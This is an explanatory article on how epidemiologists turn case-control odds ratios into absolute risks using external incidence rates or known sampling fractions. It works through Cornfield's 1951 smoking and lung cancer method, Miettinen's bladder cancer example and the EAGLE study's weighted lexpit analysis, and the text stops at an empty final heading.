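# Recovering absolute risk from case-control data with external incidence rates

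## Why a case-control study alone cannot give a person's risk

Investigators use a case-control study to find out which factors are associated with a disease. They recruit people who have the disease, the cases, and people who do not, the controls, and compare how often the two groups smoked, took a certain drug or carried a certain gene variant. Epidemiologists call any such factor an exposure. The design is popular mostly because it is cheap. If one person in ten thousand develops a disease each year, investigators who follow 100,000 healthy people for a year will see about ten cases, whereas they may be able to contact hundreds through a cancer registry.

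In a case-control study, the investigators choose how many sick and how many healthy people to recruit, so the proportion of sick people in their data doesn't reflect the proportion in the population. They can find that smokers have ten times the odds of lung cancer that non-smokers have, but not how likely a smoker is to get lung cancer, which is usually what doctors and patients want to know. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, observe that most scholars who have considered the issue recommend reporting more than ratios, and that the population figures this requires are usually missing. When such a figure is available, the calculation is short. Jerome Cornfield did it for smoking and lung cancer in 1951, using a single number from outside the study. The same problem arises outside medicine whenever people select examples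 by their outcome, as researchers do when they collect failures of AI systems.

### Risks, rates and odds

The absolute risk of a disease is the probability that a person free of it now will develop it within a stated period. If 30 of 1,000 people without the disease develop it within five years, their five-year risk is 3%.

An incidence rate is the number of new cases per person-year, a person-year being one person watched for one year while still free of the disease. It is a speed, and turning it into a probability takes a small calculation. IARC's *Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, a textbook chapter that the statisticians Norman Breslow and Nicholas Day wrote for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, sets it out. Add up the yearly rates over the period, call the sum Λ, and

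risk = 1 − e^(−Λ)

A rate of 0.02 a year for three years adds up to 0.06, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.06), or 5.8%. The two figures are close when the sum is small. The formula assumes that everyone stays at risk for the whole period. In practice, some people die of something else first, and these competing risks make the true risk lower.

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A risk of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031, so odds and risk are nearly equal when the risk is low. The difference grows as the risk rises, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3. The relative risk is the risk (or rate) in one group divided by the risk (or rate) in a reference group. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the reference group.

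### One study, two populations

Suppose investigators recruit 1,000 people who developed a disease during the past five years (cases) and 1,000 who did not (controls). They find that 600 of the cases and 200 of the controls had the exposure being studied.

The odds of exposure are 600/400, or 1.5, among the cases and 200/800, or 0.25, among the controls, so the odds ratio is 6. This ratio compares exposure between sick and healthy people, but the investigators want to compare disease between exposed and unexposed people. The odds ratio for that comparison is also 6, because both ratios equal (600 × 800)/(400 × 200).

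This study could have been run in either of two populations, each of ten million people who were free of the disease five years ago. Since then, 1% of people in the first population have developed the disease, compared with 0.01% in the second. This overall frequency is the base rate.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| People who developed the disease | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Exposed people among them | 60,000 | 600 |
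| People who did not develop it | 9,900,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Exposed people among them | 1,980,000 | 1,999,800 |
| Five-year risk, exposed | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Five-year risk, unexposed | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 6 |

In both populations, 60% of the cases and 20% of the non-cases had the exposure. An investigator who draws 1,000 cases and 1,000 non-cases from either population should therefore expect the same data: 600 exposed and 400 unexposed cases, and 200 exposed and 800 unexposed non-cases. Yet an exposed person has about one chance in 34 of falling ill in the first population and about one in 3,300 in the second. If the exposure causes the extra disease, removing it would prevent illness in about 24 of every 1,000 exposed people in the first population and about 25 of every 100,000 in the second. A doctor would have good reason to act on the first figure and perhaps to ignore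 the second.

The risks in the table come from Bayes' rule, which turns the frequency of exposure among sick people into the frequency of sickness among exposed people. Neutra and Drolette (1978), in *Estimating exposure-specific disease rates from case-control studies using Bayes' theorem*, put it to this use. Writing τ for the base rate,

risk if exposed = 0.6τ / [0.6τ + 0.2(1 − τ)]

When τ is 0.01, the formula gives exposed people a risk of 0.006/0.204, or 2.9%. For unexposed people, 0.4 replaces 0.6 and 0.8 replaces 0.2. The study provides every number in the formula except τ.

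A larger study would not help. A million cases and a million controls would fix the 60% and the 20% very precisely but give no information about τ. With one yes-or-no exposure, describing the population takes three numbers: the share of people exposed, the risk among them, and the risk among everyone else. The study yields only two, the share exposed among cases and the share exposed among controls. For any base rate above zero and below 100%, some population with that rate would produce these data.

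Statisticians call the base rate "not identifiable" from a case-control study alone. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the standard logistic regression model and shows that splitting one study into several and pooling them does not help. It also shows that the base rate can be identified by combining separate studies of different diseases in the same population, if the exposures affect those diseases differently. This is one of several ways to proceed without a known rate. Newer methods start from the same limit. As its title suggests, *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* (2024) uses a flexible model but still needs information from outside the sample.

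In principle, the missing third number could be the share of the whole population that is exposed, since King and Zeng note that the distribution of exposures would also do. This is impractical in the example. Although the base rates differ a hundredfold, the exposed share is 20.4% in the first population and 20.004% in the second. An estimate of either share from a sample of 1,000 people would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, roughly three times the difference between them.

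### When the odds ratio can stand in for the relative risk

The odds ratio is 6 in both populations, but the relative risk is slightly lower, at 5.85 where the base rate is 1% and 5.999 where it is 0.01%. If 20% of people developed the disease, the same study would be consistent with risks of 43% and 11%, and the relative risk would be only 3.9. The rare-disease approximation treats the odds ratio as a relative risk, on the assumption that the disease is uncommon enough for the difference not to matter. This assumption holds for most cancers over a year or two.

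The approximation does not supply an absolute risk. King and Zeng point out that, taken literally, it treats the base rate as zero, which makes the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people zero too, however harmful the exposure. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) involves the same trade-off for a different quantity, the probability that an exposed person who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. It offers an exact formula for when the population's disease frequency is known and an approximation for rare outcomes when it is not.

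Many studies don't need the approximation because they choose their controls differently. In the example above, the controls were people still free of the disease after five years. Investigators can instead draw controls as cases occur, from everyone at risk at the time. *Case–control studies* (Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2012) illustrates this with a town where 120,000 young women live at any time, 40,000 of them on the contraceptive pill. In one year, eight women on the pill and four others have a first heart attack. The rates are 20 and 5 per 100,000 woman-years, a ratio of 4. If investigators ask 600 women from the town whether they take the pill, on average 200 do and 400 do not, so the odds ratio, (8 × 400)/(4 × 200), is also 4. The odds ratio equals the rate ratio exactly, however common the disease is, provided the share of women on the pill holds steady over the year or the investigators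 match controls to cases by date. *Do Case-Control Studies Always Estimate Odds Ratios?* argues that such studies should report their result as a rate ratio.

This is a real improvement, but the study alone still can't give a person's risk. If the town had had 1.2 million such women and the same twelve heart attacks, the investigators would have collected the same counts of 8, 4, 200 and 400, even though the rates would have been a tenth as high.

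### Why sampling by outcome moves only the intercept

Real studies measure many exposures at once, and the usual tool for handling them is logistic regression. For one exposure the model is

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α + βx

where P is a person's risk and x is 1 for exposed people and 0 for the rest. The intercept, α, is the log odds of disease for someone unexposed. The slope, β, is the logarithm of the odds ratio. With ten exposures there are ten slopes and still only one intercept.

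Let π1 be the sampling fraction of cases, meaning the share of all cases in the population that the study took in, and π0 the sampling fraction of non-cases. IARC's *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a companion chapter by Breslow and Day, notes that π1 is typically close to 1 and π0 far smaller. Among people with a given exposure, a fraction P develop the disease and π1 of those enter the study. The other 1 − P stay healthy, and π0 of those enter. By Bayes' rule the probability that a participant is a case is

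P* = π1P / [π1P + π0(1 − P)]

The probability that the participant is a control has the same denominator, with π0(1 − P) on top. Divide the first by the second and the denominators cancel:

P*/(1 − P*) = (π1/π0) × P/(1 − P)

So the odds inside the study are the odds in the population times a constant, and the constant is the same for everybody. Take logarithms and the multiplication becomes an addition:

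α* = α + ln(π1/π0)

The slope stays the same because the model is linear in the log odds. In a model that was linear in the probability, the same sampling would also distort the slopes.

Breslow and Day note that the derivation treats each person's entry into the study as an independent event, which is not quite true when investigators fix the number of cases and controls in advance. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed more generally that investigators can fit the ordinary logistic model to case-control data as though they had followed people forward in time, and the odds ratios and their standard errors will be valid.

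The intercept will not be. In the example the fitted slope is ln 6, or 1.79, and the fitted intercept is ln 0.5, or −0.69. For an exposed person these add up to 1.10, which is odds of 3, and any statistical package will turn that into a predicted probability of 75%. It looks like a risk. In fact it is 600/800, the share of cases among the exposed people who happened to be in the study. Had the investigators recruited two controls for each case, the figure would have been 60%. With ten controls per case it would have been 23%. The exposed person's chance of illness is the same throughout, and only the recruitment budget has changed. (For unexposed people the original study gives 33%, when the true risk is 0.5% or 0.005%.)

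Subtracting ln(π1/π0) from the intercept undoes the shift. In the population with a 1% base rate, the study sampled 1,000 of 100,000 cases and 1,000 of 9,900,000 non-cases. π1/π0 is therefore 99 and its logarithm is 4.60, so the intercept drops from −0.69 to −5.29. An exposed person's odds fall from 3 to 3/99, which is a risk of 2.9%. In the other population, the study sampled every case and one in 9,999 non-cases, so an exposed person's odds fall to 3/9,999, a risk of 0.03%.

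An investigator who does not know the sampling fractions can get the same answer from the base rate. King and Zeng give the correction as

α = α* − ln{[(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]}

where ȳ is the share of cases in the study. Here ȳ is one half, so the second bracket is 1, and with τ at 0.01 the first is 99, as before. The two corrections are one and the same. The study took in some number of cases out of τN in the population, and some number of controls out of (1 − τ)N, and when one divides the first fraction by the second the population size N cancels. This is why a bare percentage is enough, and nobody needs to count the population.

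### What has to come from outside

Two kinds of outside information make it possible to calculate absolute risk from case-control data. The first is the sampling fractions, which investigators may know if they took their cases from a registry covering a defined area and drew their controls at random from a list of its residents. When the study has captured every case of a rare disease, the control fraction alone is enough, and the risk in any exposure group is roughly that fraction times the group's ratio of cases to controls. *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* gives this formula but notes that the fraction is generally unknown. In a hospital study, it is hard to say what share of the population the controls represent, because that population is everyone who would come to the hospital if ill, which Breslow and Day call "more imaginary than real".

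The other kind is the population's overall rate of the disease, which a cancer registry may publish even if it had no connection to the study. This rate averages over exposed and unexposed people, so finding the rate among people at the lowest risk also requires the attributable risk, the share of disease that would be absent if everyone were at that lowest level.

Both corrections assume that the cases in the study resemble the cases in the target population, and that the controls resemble its non-cases. That is, π1 and π0 may depend on disease status but not on exposure. In an example from Breslow and Day, the exposure doubles the rate of disease, and a fair sample of controls gives an odds ratio of about 2. But if the investigators reach 10% of the exposed non-cases and only 5% of the unexposed ones, the odds ratio falls to 1.02, and the exposure appears to have almost no effect.

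A correct base rate does not repair such an error. Suppose the recruiters in the first population recruited too many exposed controls, so that 30% of the controls had the exposure instead of 20%. With the true base rate of 1%, the formula gives exposed people a risk of 2.0% instead of 2.9%, and gives unexposed people a risk that is slightly too high. This happens because the base rate sets only the overall level of risk, while the way that risk divides between exposed and unexposed people still depends on the study.

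### Calibration and discrimination

Once a model produces absolute risks, researchers can check its calibration, which is the agreement between the number of cases it predicts and the number that occur. Epidemiologists often give calibration as the expected/observed ratio, or E/O. An E/O of 1 is perfect, and 2 means the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who get the disease above people who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

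A model can be badly calibrated without any loss of discrimination. Suppose someone applies the risks worked out for the 1% population to the 0.01% population. The model predicts about 99,000 cases among the ten million people, but only 1,000 occur, so the E/O ratio is 99. The AUC is still 0.70, the same as in the 1% population, because it depends only on ranking, and exposed people still rank above unexposed people. Even the raw 75% and 33% give an AUC of 0.70. Investigators can therefore estimate discrimination from the case-control data alone, but to test calibration they have to follow people from the target population and count how many fall ill.

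## Smoking and lung cancer in 1951: odds turned into rates with one population figure

In 1950 several research teams published case-control studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Of these, later investigators most often took Doll and Hill (1950), *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, as their model. Doll and Hill asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of every patient who came in with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. They compared the smoking histories of the lung cancer patients with those of people in the same hospitals for other reasons.

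Norman Breslow, in his handbook chapter *Case-Control Studies*, recalls that these reports met "bitter criticism". Investigators usually ran a significance test on the two groups, which could show that smoking was more common among the patients than chance would explain. Critics replied that what mattered was the rate of disease in smokers and non-smokers, and that comparing the habits of sick and well people gave no information about those rates.

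Jerome Cornfield, an American government statistician, answered them in 1951 in *A method of estimating comparative rates from clinical data*. He justified treating the odds ratio as a relative risk when the disease is rare, and he pointed out that anyone who knew the disease's overall frequency from another source could calculate the absolute rate in each group.

### From two smoking shares to two rates

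The calculation takes three numbers: the share of smokers among people with the disease (p1), the share of smokers among people without it (p2), and the proportion of the whole population that has the disease (P). Cornfield (1956), in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, wrote it out as

smokers: p1P / [p1P + p2(1 − P)]

non-smokers: (1 − p1)P / [(1 − p1)P + (1 − p2)(1 − P)]

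This is Bayes' rule again. Lung cancer is so rare in any one year that the first denominator is almost exactly p2 and the second almost exactly 1 − p2. That leaves

smokers ≈ P × p1/p2

non-smokers ≈ P × (1 − p1)/(1 − p2)

For the 1951 paper, Cornfield used data from a hospital study by Robert Schrek and colleagues. In the comparison he used, smokers made up 77% of the lung cancer patients and 58% of the other patients. The rate among smokers is then 0.77/0.58, or 1.33 times the population's rate, and the rate among non-smokers is 0.23/0.42, or 0.55 times. Multiplying each ratio by the population's rate gives the absolute rate for that group.

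Doll and Hill did the same thing on a larger scale in 1952. They kept only the cases and controls from Greater London, because government records gave the population and the lung cancer deaths there by age and sex. Breslow reconstructs their figures. Greater London had 937,000 men aged 45 to 64, and 1,474 of them died of lung cancer each year, a rate of 1.57 per 1,000.

Of the 932 controls in that age group, 38 did not smoke. If the controls were typical, about 38,200 of London's 937,000 men did not smoke either. Of the 539 cases, two were non-smokers, which corresponds to about 5.5 of the 1,474 deaths. Dividing 5.5 by 38,200 gives 0.14 deaths per 1,000 non-smokers a year. The other 537 cases and 894 controls, treated in the same way, give about 1,468.5 deaths among 898,800 smokers, or 1.63 per 1,000. The method works just as well for finer groups:

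| Cigarettes a day | Controls | Cases | Estimated men in London | Estimated deaths a year | Deaths per 1,000 men a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 2 | 38,000 | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| 1–4 | 87 | 19 | 87,000 | 52 | 0.59 |
| 5–14 | 397 | 197 | 399,000 | 539 | 1.35 |
| 15–24 | 279 | 171 | 280,000 | 468 | 1.67 |
| 25–49 | 119 | 129 | 120,000 | 353 | 2.95 |
| 50 or more | 12 | 21 | 12,000 | 57 | 4.76 |

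A man could use the last column to estimate his own risk. If a rate of 2.95 per 1,000 a year held for twenty years, his chance of dying of lung cancer would be 5.7%, ignoring other causes of death, compared with 0.3% for a non-smoker. The rate for non-smokers is shaky, though, because it depends on two patients. One more non-smoker among the cases would have raised it from 0.14 to 0.21 per 1,000.

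The London rates are death rates, while the cases were living patients. Cornfield thought this mattered little for lung cancer, which was usually fatal after a fairly constant interval. The registration system also recorded every death, whereas nobody had a complete count of new cases. His own formulas used prevalence, the proportion of people who have the disease at a given moment, which for many other diseases would be a poor substitute for incidence. If an exposure made patients die sooner, fewer of them would be alive to count, and the exposure would look safer than it was.

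### Why the ratio survived and the rates did not

When one rate is divided by the other, P cancels:

relative risk ≈ p1(1 − p2) / [(1 − p1)p2]

Cornfield's 1951 shares give a ratio of 2.4, and the London data give 11.4.

The cancellation works only if the disease is rare among the exposed as well as overall. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and 20% of cases but only 0.1% of controls had some unusual exposure. The odds ratio is 250, but the full formulas give exposed people a 67% risk and everyone else 0.8%, so the relative risk is only 83. Smoking was far too common for this problem to arise with lung cancer.

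Because the ratio needed no outside figure, investigators could report it from any hospital, even one whose patients came from no definable population. It was also easier to handle statistically. Cornfield spent most of the 1956 paper on confidence limits for the ratio, using the fact that once the row and column totals of the table are fixed, the probability of the data depends only on the ratio. In one example, 3 of 63 physicians with lung cancer were non-smokers, as were 11 of 43 controls. The 95% limits put the non-smokers' risk between 3% and 62% of the smokers' risk, a wide range that still excludes equality. He could calculate these limits without knowing how many physicians get lung cancer.

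He also used the ratio to compare studies from different places. In all fourteen that he listed on smoking and lung cancer, smokers had the higher risk, although the ratios ranged from 1.2 to 36.4.

The argument over causation gave epidemiologists another reason to prefer relative risk. The eminent statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that some inherited trait might both cause lung cancer and make people want to smoke. Samuel Greenhouse, also a statistician, recounts the reply in a collection of writings on Cornfield compiled by Milo Schield. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and the trait explains all of it, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had it, more than 45% of smokers would need to have it. If one non-smoker in nine had it, more than 100% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. Nobody had found such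 a trait. The difference between the two London rates, about 1.5 deaths per 1,000 men a year, would hardly have constrained Fisher's explanation.

These are good reasons for using the ratio to decide whether smoking causes cancer, but they have little bearing on what to tell a particular smoker. The habit of reporting only ratios was a drawback there, because it led many epidemiologists to believe that a case-control study could not lead to rates at all, which is close to what the critics had said before 1951.

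### When the controls do not smoke as the population does

A better reason for caution about the rates was that Doll and Hill used hospital patients to estimate p2, which in Cornfield's formulas is the share of smokers among all people without the disease. Smoking also contributes to heart disease and bronchitis, so a hospital's other patients may well include a larger share of smokers than the local population does. Mantel and Haenszel (1959) observed that the right controls are not obvious when a disease occurs sporadically. For diseases that kill most patients, they mentioned studying only people who had died and using deaths from other causes as the controls. That would have the same problem, because smoking causes some of those deaths too.

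The London figures show how much this could matter. Keep the overall rate at exactly 1.57 per 1,000 and the cases as they were, and suppose the true share of non-smokers among London men differed from the 4.1% found among the controls:

| True share of non-smokers | Deaths per 1,000 non-smokers | Deaths per 1,000 smokers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.29 | 1.60 | 5.5 |
| 4.1% (as in the controls) | 0.14 | 1.63 | 11.4 |
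| 8% | 0.07 | 1.70 | 23 |
| 12% | 0.05 | 1.78 | 37 |

The two rates must average out to 1.57, so an error that lowers one raises the other. Because nearly all the men smoked, the smokers' rate stays close to the overall rate whatever the controls were like, and the non-smokers' rate has most of the proportional error. With Cornfield's 1951 shares, the groups are closer in size, so an error changes both rates noticeably. If 50% of people without lung cancer smoked instead of 58%, the smokers' rate would be 1.54 times the population's rate instead of 1.33 times, and the non-smokers' rate would be 0.46 times instead of 0.55 times.

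Errors of this size are plausible. In the fourteen studies that Cornfield listed, the share of non-smokers among the controls ranged from 4.5% to 30%. Differences between the populations studied probably explain part of that spread, but are unlikely to explain all of it. An investigator who doubts the controls can take p2 from a survey of smoking in the general population, and the calculation then no longer uses the controls.

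The ratio is no more reliable, since it ranges from 5.5 to 37 in the table. The smokers' absolute rate is the most stable of the three results in this example.

### Miettinen's extension to rates by age and long-term risks

By the 1970s, epidemiologists commonly believed that a case-control study gives a relative risk only if the disease is rare, and that it cannot give the rates and risks themselves. Miettinen (1976), in *Estimability and estimation in case-referent studies*, called these ideas "overly superficial and restrictive".

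He argued that Cornfield's reasoning suits studies, such as those of birth defects, in which investigators choose cases and controls after the whole period of risk is over. In most cancer studies, investigators instead recruit patients as they fall ill, as in the earlier example of heart attacks and the contraceptive pill, so the odds ratio is a rate ratio and doesn't require assuming that the disease is rare. Many modern textbooks still give only Cornfield's justification, according to *BIOS602* (2010), a set of course notes on case-control studies.

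To get from the ratio to the rates, Miettinen used the overall incidence rate at each age and the attributable risk for smoking:

attributable risk = share of smokers among cases × (rate ratio − 1)/rate ratio

non-smokers' rate = overall rate × (1 − attributable risk)

smokers' rate = rate ratio × non-smokers' rate

His example was a study of bladder cancer in eastern Massachusetts, where Philip Cole and colleagues had identified every new case over 18 months. Among men aged 50 to 54 there were 35 cases in a population of 77,400, or 30 per 100,000 man-years. The interviewers had reached 24 smokers and one non-smoker among these cases, and 22 smokers and four non-smokers among the controls. The rate ratio is (24/1)/(22/4), or 4.36, and the attributable risk is 0.96 × 3.36/4.36, or 0.74. The non-smokers' rate is then 30 × 0.26, about 8 per 100,000, and the smokers' rate is 4.36 times that,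 about 34. Miettinen repeated this for each age group, with a variant of the formula for the one in which smokers had the lower rate:

| Age | All men, study area | All men, Connecticut registry | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 30 | 29 | 34 | 8 |
| 55–59 | 51 | 48 | 54 | 27 |
| 60–64 | 56 | 65 | 52 | 110 |
| 65–69 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 60 |
| 70–74 | 180 | 170 | 230 | 90 |
| 75–79 | 220 | 200 | 260 | 150 |

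(New cases per 100,000 man-years.)

The last step is to add up the rates. Each applies for five years, so a smoker aged 50 accumulates (34 + 54 + 52 + 140 + 230 + 260) × 5/100,000, or 0.0385, by age 80. That is a 30-year risk of 3.8% (95% limits 3.3% and 4.4%). A non-smoker's risk is 2.2%. Both risks are overstated because they were calculated without allowing for competing risks, and the smoker's is overstated more because smokers are more likely to die of something else first.

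Cole's team had counted the cases and knew the size of the population, so they could calculate overall rates from the study itself. Most studies do not allow this, which makes the Connecticut column more interesting. It uses rates recorded a few years earlier by a neighbouring region's cancer registry, and gives 30-year risks of about 3.7% and 2.2%, almost the same as those calculated from the study's own rates.

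The split between smokers and non-smokers is the weaker part of the calculation. At ages 60 to 64, non-smokers appear to have twice the smokers' rate, but this result depends on five non-smoking cases and three non-smoking controls. That age group contributes a quarter of the non-smokers' 30-year total, and a better registry would not correct the split.

In Miettinen's example, the ratio of the two 30-year risks is 1.7, although the rate ratio at ages 50 to 54 was 4.36. When the risks are small, the long-term ratio is an average of the ratios at each age, weighted by the non-smokers' incidence rates. The high ratio among men in their early fifties has little effect on this average because few of them get bladder cancer. Calculating even the relative risk over several decades therefore requires incidence rates, unless the rate ratio is the same at every age.

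## Lung cancer in Lombardy: absolute risk from known sampling fractions

Like the bladder cancer study that Miettinen used, the EAGLE study of lung cancer in northern Italy can give absolute risks without an external incidence rate, because its investigators knew how many residents each control represented, separately by age, sex and area.

*Environment And Genetics in Lung cancer Etiology (EAGLE) study* (Landi, Consonni and colleagues, 2008) describes a case-control study in 216 municipalities in and around Milan, Monza, Brescia, Pavia and Varese, with 1.64 million residents aged 35 to 79. From April 2002 to February 2005, doctors at 13 hospitals searched the daily admission logs for residents with newly diagnosed lung cancer, and the study enrolled 2,101 confirmed cases. To find controls, the investigators divided the health service's register of residents into 90 strata (five areas, two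 sexes and nine age bands) and drew names at random within each. They recruited 2,120 controls.

The investigators sampled controls more heavily from the strata where lung cancer is common, so that the controls would resemble the cases in age, sex and area. As a result, the controls are not representative of the population. Men make up 76% of the controls but only 47% of the residents.

### Weighting each person by the inverse of the sampling fraction

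If investigators interview one man in every 479, each man they interview can represent 479 men. This is inverse-probability weighting, in which a person's weight is one divided by the sampling fraction. In *A regression model for risk difference estimation in population-based case–control studies*, Kovalchik, De Matteis and colleagues (2013) applied it to the 1,943 EAGLE cases and 2,116 controls with complete interviews. They assumed that the hospitals had found all the cases, so they gave every case a weight of 1.

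Their simplest example uses only sex. The 1,617 male controls came from a population of 774,221, so each has a weight of about 479. The 499 female controls came from 851,550, so each has a weight of about 1,706. There were 1,537 male and 406 female cases, and the three-year risks (the study ran for 34 months) are

men: 1,537/(1,537 + 774,221) ≈ 2.0 per 1,000

women: 406/(406 + 851,550) ≈ 0.5 per 1,000

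The controls' answers play no part in these two figures, which are just cases divided by people. They matter once the question is about smoking. Applying the same two weights to the smoking histories gives:

| | Cases | Controls | People the controls represent | Three-year risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who never smoked | 29 | 397 | 190,000 | 15 |
| Men who had smoked | 1,508 | 1,220 | 584,000 | 258 |
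| Women who never smoked | 103 | 282 | 481,000 | 21 |
| Women who had smoked | 303 | 217 | 370,000 | 82 |

These risks are rough because a single weight for each sex ignores that the controls are older than the population. The full analysis needs a separate weight for each stratum. The sampling fraction of controls differs across strata, so a single correction to the intercept would not be enough.

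### Why the odds ratios had left the comparison of the sexes unclear

Among the people interviewed, the odds of being a case were 1,537/1,617 for men and 406/499 for women, an odds ratio of 1.17. In the population, men had about four times the risk of women. The odds ratio was lower because the investigators matched controls to cases by sex, recruiting about as many men among the controls as among the cases.

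Researchers who match cases and controls on sex can still test whether smoking multiplies the odds of lung cancer more in one sex than the other. De Matteis and colleagues (2013), in *Are Women Who Smoke at Higher Risk for Lung Cancer Than Men Who Smoke?*, compared how steeply the odds rose with pack-years in women and men, where one pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The rise was less steep in women, with an odds ratio for the interaction between sex and smoking of 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.62). When they excluded people who had never smoked, the interaction odds ratio was 0.63 (0.29 to 1.37), which is compatible with no difference. They concluded only that the data did not support a higher susceptibility in women.

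The result depended heavily on the never-smokers, and the table's odds ratios for smoking, 17 in men and 3.8 in women, may explain why. The women's ratio seems to be lower both because women who never smoked had a higher risk than men who never smoked and because women who smoked had a lower risk than men who smoked. An odds ratio can't separate these two differences.

### The lexpit model

To adjust for age and other factors, Kovalchik and colleagues needed a regression model that would give differences in risk. A purely additive model, in which each factor adds so many cases per 100,000, can produce risks below zero or above one. A logistic model cannot, but its coefficients are odds ratios. Their lexpit model (short for "linear-expit") combines the two:

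R(x, z) = βx + expit(γ₀ + γz)

R is the risk over the study period, and expit(u) = e^u/(1 + e^u) turns log odds into a probability. The factors in x add to the risk, so each β is a risk difference. The factors in z multiply the odds of the risk that remains after subtracting βx. The analyst chooses which factors go in x and which go in z. For EAGLE, x contained sex, pack-years and their interaction, and z contained age, education, occupation, tobacco smoke at work, use of cigars or pipes, depth of inhalation and years since quitting.

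The fitting procedure looks for the coefficients that maximise a weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w [y ln R + (1 − y) ln(1 − R)]

where y is 1 for a case and 0 for a control, and w is the person's weight. A control with a weight of 479 contributes as much as 479 identical healthy people would. The software considers only coefficients that keep R between 0 and 1 for every combination of factors in the data. The usual standard errors would be far too small, because they would treat 1.6 million people as observed when the investigators had interviewed about 2,100 controls. Kovalchik and colleagues therefore calculated them with methods from survey statistics.

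| Effect on three-year risk | Cases per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman, among people who never smoked | +4.6 | −1.8 to 11.0 |
| Ten more pack-years, in men | +52.9 | 31.9 to 73.8 |
| Women's pack-year effect minus men's | −39.3 | −70.1 to −8.6 |

Ten more pack-years therefore add 13.6 cases per 100,000 in women (52.9 − 39.3). The interval for never-smokers includes zero, so the higher risk among women who never smoked is only suggestive. There is better evidence that the effect of smoking differs between the sexes, although the size of that difference is very uncertain. On these estimates, men's risk exceeds women's after little more than one pack-year.

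Kovalchik and colleagues suggest that some countries might want different screening criteria for men and women. Guidelines at the time recommended scans from age 55 to 75 for people with at least 30 pack-years. Kovalchik and colleagues put the gap between a man and a similar woman who both have 30 pack-years at more than 1,100 cases per 100,000, but this can't be right, because their own coefficients give 3 × 39.3 − 4.6, or about 113. The published figure seems to come from multiplying the effect of ten pack-years by 30 instead of 3. (They also convert the 4.6 per 100,000 over 34 months into a yearly rate of 13, when dividing by 2.8 years gives 1.6.) A gap of about one case per 1,000 over three years is still large compared with an average male risk of 2 per 1,000, but it makes a weaker case for separate criteria than the published number.

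The choice of x and z also involves a questionable assumption. Because pack-years are in the additive part of the model and age is in the other, ten more pack-years add the same 52.9 cases per 100,000 for a man of 45 as for a man of 75. This is hard to believe because lung cancer is much rarer at 45, so the figure is best read as an average over the ages studied. The lexpit model still fit somewhat better than the alternatives. A statistic measuring the mismatch between predicted and observed risks was 15.9 for the lexpit model, 18.2 for a weighted logistic model and 20.8 for a purely additive one.

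### Missed cases

The weight of 1 for every case is too low. Landi and colleagues estimate that the 13 hospitals saw about 80% of the area's lung cancer patients. Consonni, Carugno and colleagues (2018), in *Outdoor particulate matter (PM10) exposure and lung cancer risk*, report that the team chose municipalities where more than 80% of patients went to one of these hospitals. Of the eligible patients identified, 86.6% took part, and about 92.5% of the confirmed cases had interviews complete enough for the lexpit analysis.

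Multiplying the three percentages gives 64%, so the analysis probably included fewer than two-thirds of the cases. If the missing patients resembled the others, each case should have had a weight of about 1.56. The three-year risks would then be about 3.1 per 1,000 for men and 0.7 for women, instead of 2.0 and 0.5. Ten more pack-years would add about 80 cases per 100,000 men, instead of 53.

The odds ratios would stay the same, so epidemiologists who report only ratios can be more relaxed about missed cases.

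### Refusals

Of the eligible controls, 72.4% took part. The weights partly correct for those who did not, because the divisor is the number of people interviewed, not the number invited. When someone refuses, each participant in the same stratum represents more people. This works if those who refuse smoke about as much as those who accept.

Suppose instead that 80% of men who had never smoked agreed to take part, but only 70% of men who had smoked, which keeps average participation about right. Never-smokers would then be 22% of the male population, compared with 25% of the controls. With the two-weight calculation, never-smokers' risk would be 17 per 100,000 instead of 15, and smokers' risk would be 250 instead of 258. This difference in participation has a smaller effect than the missed cases, but it also changes the risk ratio between smokers and never-smokers.

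EAGLE's recruitment gives some idea of how likely this is. In a telephone survey before the study, only 30% of 1,053 residents said they would take part, with modest variation by tobacco use. The team then tried petrol coupons, home interviews, a letter from the mayor of Milan and calls from family doctors, and raised participation to about 72%. Controls recruited with many incentives more often had a family history of lung cancer than those recruited with few, and there was weaker evidence that they knew less about the dangers of smoking and were less inclined to quit. People who are hard to recruit may therefore differ in ways that matter, and more than a quarter of eligible controls still refused.

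Arbogast, Lin and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Incidence Rates from Population-Based Case-Control Studies in the Presence of Nonrespondents*, propose modelling the refusals. They fit one logistic model for the disease and another for the probability that an invited person responds. Each participant's weight is one divided by the product of the selection probability and the predicted response probability. If investigators invite one man in 400, a participant with a predicted response probability of 80% has a weight of 500, and one with a probability of 70% has a weight of 571. In their simulations, ignoring non-response could severely bias the incidence rates.

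To fit the response model, investigators need some information about the people who refused to take part. The EAGLE team asked these patients a few questions about smoking and demographics. If refusal depends on something nobody recorded, the correction will not account for it.

### Large weights

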